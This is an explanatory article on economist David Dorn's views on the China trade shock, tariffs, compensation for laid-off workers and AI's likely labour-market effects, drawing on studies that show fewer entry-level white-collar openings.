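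Dorn opposed the tariffs that Trump planned for his second term. In December 2024, Schmid asked him what he would say first as Trump's chief economic adviser. Dorn answered, "Mr. President, renounce the tariffs you have announced", and joked that this would cost him the job. He said that with low unemployment and falling inflation, the best outcome would be for Trump to avoid economic experiments and go golfing instead.

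He said this before the new tariffs took effect, so his prediction was based largely on the first term. In May 2025, during Trump's second term, Autor and colleagues again wrote that the first-term tariffs had not brought the promised factory jobs, but they did not estimate the effects of the new ones. They warned that imports of Chinese electric vehicles, solar panels and semiconductor chips could cause a second China shock, with consequences that would depend partly on how the United States responded.

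Dorn and Hanson also discussed tariffs in *Handbook Talk with Gordon Hanson & David Dorn*, an undated RFBerlin podcast about the new *Handbook of Labor Economics*, which contains *Places versus people*. According to the host's summary, they suggested that tariffs often fail to create jobs and can provoke retaliation that makes job losses worse. They called on policymakers to consider this evidence and focus on measures that support workers and promote innovation.

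## What Dorn says about automation and AI

Trade Adjustment Assistance helped laid-off workers only if an investigator found that trade was to blame. In October 2021, Autor and colleagues criticized this condition. "Presumably, job loss is equally scarring", they wrote, whether it comes from imports, new technology, government regulation or something else. Economists call job loss scarring because people who lose a job earn significantly less than similar people who kept theirs, even years later.

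If they are right, the cause of a layoff is a poor guide to who needs help. The cause can also be hard to establish. For example, a furniture maker under pressure from Chinese imports might buy automatic cutting machines and dismiss 40 operators. Trade and technology would both have contributed to the layoffs, but under a program for victims of trade, the operators' benefits would depend on which of the two an investigator blamed.

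### Does the cause of a layoff matter?

The word "presumably" matters because Autor and colleagues assumed this equality and did not test it. The closest evidence they cite is a 2019 study by Charles, Hurst and Schwartz of zones that lost many manufacturing jobs after 2000. Employment rates and wages there fell further up to 2017, whether imports, automation or something else had eliminated the jobs. This supports the claim for factory regions, but Autor and colleagues say they do not know whether it holds outside manufacturing.

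Autor and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Davis and von Wachter, which found that the lasting loss of earnings is more severe when a mass layoff happens during a recession. They use this to explain why the China shock hurt so much, since whole towns were in a slump of their own when the factories laid people off.

Two layoffs with the same cause can therefore do very different amounts of harm. This weakens the claim that all job loss is equally scarring, but it doesn't weaken the case for ignoring the cause when compensating workers. A program could pay more where local unemployment is high, or where new jobs pay much less than the old ones, regardless of what eliminated the job.

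### The comparison with coal

Autor and colleagues also compared the China shock with the decline of coal mining, which lost jobs because production technology and energy demand both changed. The industry employed 263,600 people in 1979 and 80,400 in 2000.

Coal's decline had a similar pattern of effects. By 2006, the employment rate had fallen 0.32 percentage points more in a heavily exposed zone (the 95th percentile) than in a zone with median exposure. By 2019, labor income per worker had fallen about 0.9% relative to the median zone. People were slow to leave, and a statistically clear fall in the working-age population appeared only after 2016, more than 35 years after the decline began.

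The China shock lowered the average zone's employment rate by 1.55 points between 2001 and 2019, far more than coal's decline, which lowered it by about 0.04 points per decade. Coal's effect was smaller partly because only 258 of the 722 zones had any coal jobs.

Places that the Great Recession hit hard recovered better. By 2016, the effect on their employment rates was less than a third of what it had been in 2009. It then grew again to nearly half its 2009 size, but these places were also gaining people quickly, which Autor and colleagues consider a good sign. The contrast suggests that a region recovers more easily from a temporary slump than from losing its main industry.

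The paper advises preparing for foreseeable job losses before they arrive, and applies this advice to the energy transition. Jobs in coal, oil and gas are in known places, and new jobs in wind and solar power may be far away. Policymakers therefore know enough to plan help for the workers and regions that will lose. The paper mentions "ongoing automation and roboticization" as another common source of local job losses, but doesn't propose a plan for AI. Its advice would also be harder to apply to AI, because nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate or where those jobs are.

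### Why Dorn does not expect mass unemployment

Dorn's own statements about AI mainly concern whether there will be enough work. In Stöcklin's *Less Inequality with AI*, a University of Zurich magazine article from October 2024, he said that the fear of mass unemployment rests on the mistaken assumption that people and machines share a fixed amount of work. New technology also creates kinds of work that did not exist before.

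He was similarly calm at a public discussion in Zurich, described in *We will not be redundant* (Stöcklin, November 2024). "AI is not turning the world upside down, I don't see a revolution", Dorn said. He saw no sign that AI was eliminating jobs on a large scale. The computer scientist Abraham Bernstein, who spoke alongside him, thought a revolution might be coming. Dorn said there was not enough labor market data to tell whether AI would eventually threaten highly skilled jobs.

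He gave a fuller explanation in a talk in Madrid, published in May 2025. According to the host's summary, Bankinter Innovation Foundation's *The Future of Work in the Age of Physical Artificial Intelligence*, he gave three reasons why work has survived earlier waves of automation:

1. **New occupations.** A new technology needs people to develop and run it, such as data engineers.
2. **More productive workers.** Technology often helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. This can reduce or increase hiring, depending on the job.
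3. **More spending.** Higher productivity makes society richer, and people spend some of the extra money on services they could not afford before. Dorn's examples were dog sitters, theme park employees and sommeliers.

Dorn illustrated the second reason with a company that has two accountants. If AI lets each of them do twice as much work, the company will probably keep only one. But if researchers become more productive, they make more discoveries, and it may be worth hiring more of them.

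The difference is how much more work employers want once each worker can do more. Suppose each accountant used to handle 100 files a year, and AI raises this to 200. A company with 200 files now needs one accountant instead of two. If cheaper accounting attracted enough customers to raise the total to 600 files, the company would need three.

Dorn also said that automation usually takes over particular tasks rather than whole occupations. When cash machines took over handing out money, for instance, bank employees spent more time on customer service and financial advice. His university's payment system already uses AI to classify expenses, which is only one part of an administrative job.

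But an occupation can survive while many of its jobs disappear. In Dorn's example, accounting still exists after AI arrives, but one of two accountants is out of work. New jobs for dog sitters may keep total employment up without matching the salary she lost.

Dorn's optimism about total employment is therefore consistent with his concern for people hurt by trade. The China shock did not cause lasting mass unemployment across the United States either, but it hurt particular workers and towns.

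Dorn was more cautious than Autor about the benefits of AI. Autor has argued that AI could reduce inequality by letting people with less training do more expert work, for example by letting nurses analyze X-rays. In the October 2024 article, Dorn found this plausible for some occupations but thought it was too early to know where AI would lead. But a month later, he said that training with AI helps inexperienced workers become experienced faster.

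### No compensation plan for AI

Dorn's view had changed little by late 2025. On November 19, he shared a Bluesky post quoting him in the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger: "I'm convinced that AI will not lead to mass unemployment." He added that some occupations might lose relevance but that new fields would emerge, as in earlier technological revolutions. His press list also includes a November 21 interview headlined with a similar point: half of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago.

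Dorn did not propose a program to compensate workers hurt by AI in the two 2024 articles, the summary of his Madrid talk, the Tages-Anzeiger quotation or his June 2025 essay, *Globalization, automation, and the future of work*. In the essay, he wrote that worries about job security were rising as AI changed workplaces, but he listed "Which government policies help workers and their communities to adjust?" among the challenges still to address.

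The stronger safety net that Dorn generally supports would also help people who lose their jobs to AI, and so would helping laid-off workers regardless of the cause, as argued in 2021. But this is an inference from his views on trade and job loss, and he has not proposed it as a policy for AI.

### How AI differs from the China shock

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organization, argues in *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) that AI is likely to do much less damage than Chinese imports did. It compares the workers and places most exposed to each.

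For trade, EIG looks at the 5% of workers in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15% of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. For AI, it uses a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, which estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could help people finish in half the time or less. Nobody knows how large this share must be before jobs are at risk, so EIG tries several cutoffs. The broadest group includes everyone for whom it is at least half:

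| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Most exposed to AI (broadest group) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers | 5% | 27% |
| Share of the group with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Share of the group in the top third of earners | about 33% | 43% |

Education and pay matter because better-paid workers coped well with Chinese competition. Over 16 years, low-wage manufacturing workers in highly exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of their initial earnings, compared with similar workers in less exposed industries. For the best-paid third, the loss was close to zero.

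EIG also finds that exposure to AI is spread much more evenly across the country than exposure to the China shock was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to the China shock had on average 5.8 times the exposure of a typical zone, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times. If job losses are spread as evenly, fewer towns will lose most of their employers at once, and laid-off workers will have a better chance of finding work nearby. Support for individuals would then matter more than aid to particular regions.

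Workers exposed to AI don't necessarily lose their jobs. A lawyer and an office clerk may both use AI for half their tasks, but the law firm may take on more cases while the clerk's employer cuts staff. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. They project that more than 70% of jobs in shrinking occupations could be in the bottom 40% of the pay scale, mostly in office support, retail and transportation.

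This projection covers other forms of automation and broader economic trends as well as AI. In October 2024 Dorn said that consulting firms overestimate the changes AI will bring and overlook the occupations it will create. Still, the McKinsey figures show how AI could affect many well-paid people while job losses fall mainly on low-paid people, who had the most trouble recovering from the China shock.

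It is also uncertain how quickly AI could displace workers. EIG accepts that AI could displace office workers faster than imports displaced factory workers, since an employer may only need to install new software. It considers a sudden, very large shock unlikely because AI needs data centers and other hardware that take time to build. It also says that if losses did spread across the whole country, the central bank could respond by lowering interest rates, which did little to help a few struggling towns in the 2000s. Even if lower rates raised total employment, they would not restore the value of skills that employers no longer need.

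Autor is more worried than EIG. In an undated press interview quoted by MIT, he said that American firms experienced the China shock as "a pure negative competitive shock" because they suddenly could not charge their old prices. AI can instead raise firms' productivity and lower prices, so employers that save money with it have a strong reason to adopt it quickly, which could make it more disruptive to workers. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Autor said his work with Dorn and Hanson had shown how scarring rapid change can be when people lose "career jobs".

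### Fewer openings for beginners

By 2026, more evidence was available than when Dorn first spoke about AI. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers. Its main finding, as Irwin and Brown (2026) describe it in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

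According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it had barely changed in the broader economy.

AI may not be the only cause. The report's researchers also point to higher interest rates and companies reversing their heavy hiring during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their earlier pace.

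Evidence from Europe also points to weaker demand in the occupations most exposed to AI. In Germany, the ifo Institute working paper *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) found that employment of young people starting their careers was falling in these occupations, while overall employment was stable. In Switzerland, researchers at ETH Zurich found signs in unemployment records and job advertisements that employers wanted fewer workers in such occupations. Netzwoche reported on their study in *Künstliche Intelligenz hinterlässt deutliche Spuren auf dem Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt* (2025) less than a month before Dorn shared the post about mass unemployment.

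These findings do not contradict Dorn's prediction, since none of them shows mass unemployment. But they show that AI can hurt a particular group while total employment holds up, much as Chinese imports did.

They also weaken EIG's argument that education will protect people from AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as one in a major recession. EIG's evidence on earnings comes from people who already had jobs when Chinese competition arrived. Graduates looking for their first job have a degree but no experience or professional contacts.

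### Helping people who never got the job

The trade research similarly found that more than half of the long-run decline in factory jobs came from fewer young people entering manufacturing. But American aid for people hurt by trade was mainly for workers who had lost a job.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, even a program that ignores the cause of a layoff will miss many of the people AI harms, because they have not been laid off. Dorn and his co-authors have not drawn this conclusion in their statements on AI. Unemployment benefits usually depend on previous earnings, so a 23-year-old who has never had a steady job may get nothing. A wage subsidy like TAA's would not work for that person, because there is no earlier, higher wage to compare with the new one.

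These people would also be hard to identify. Unlike a laid-off accountant, who can name her former employer, a graduate who did not get an accounting job cannot prove that the company would have hired him without AI. The 1.5 million figure is the gap between two lines on a chart, so nobody can list the people it includes, and compensating each of them for their losses is impossible in practice. Help would have to go to young job seekers in general, for example through training that does not require a previous job or subsidies for employers that hire beginners.

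RAISE US, which co-published the November report, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training. It is working first with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah to connect schools more closely with employers (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an interest in presenting the problem as one that training can solve.

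Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that the government should put full employment ahead of cash payments for lost jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs could go to graduates seeking their first job as well as to laid-off clerks, though many would require new qualifications. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of jobs in growing occupations require a credential or certification.
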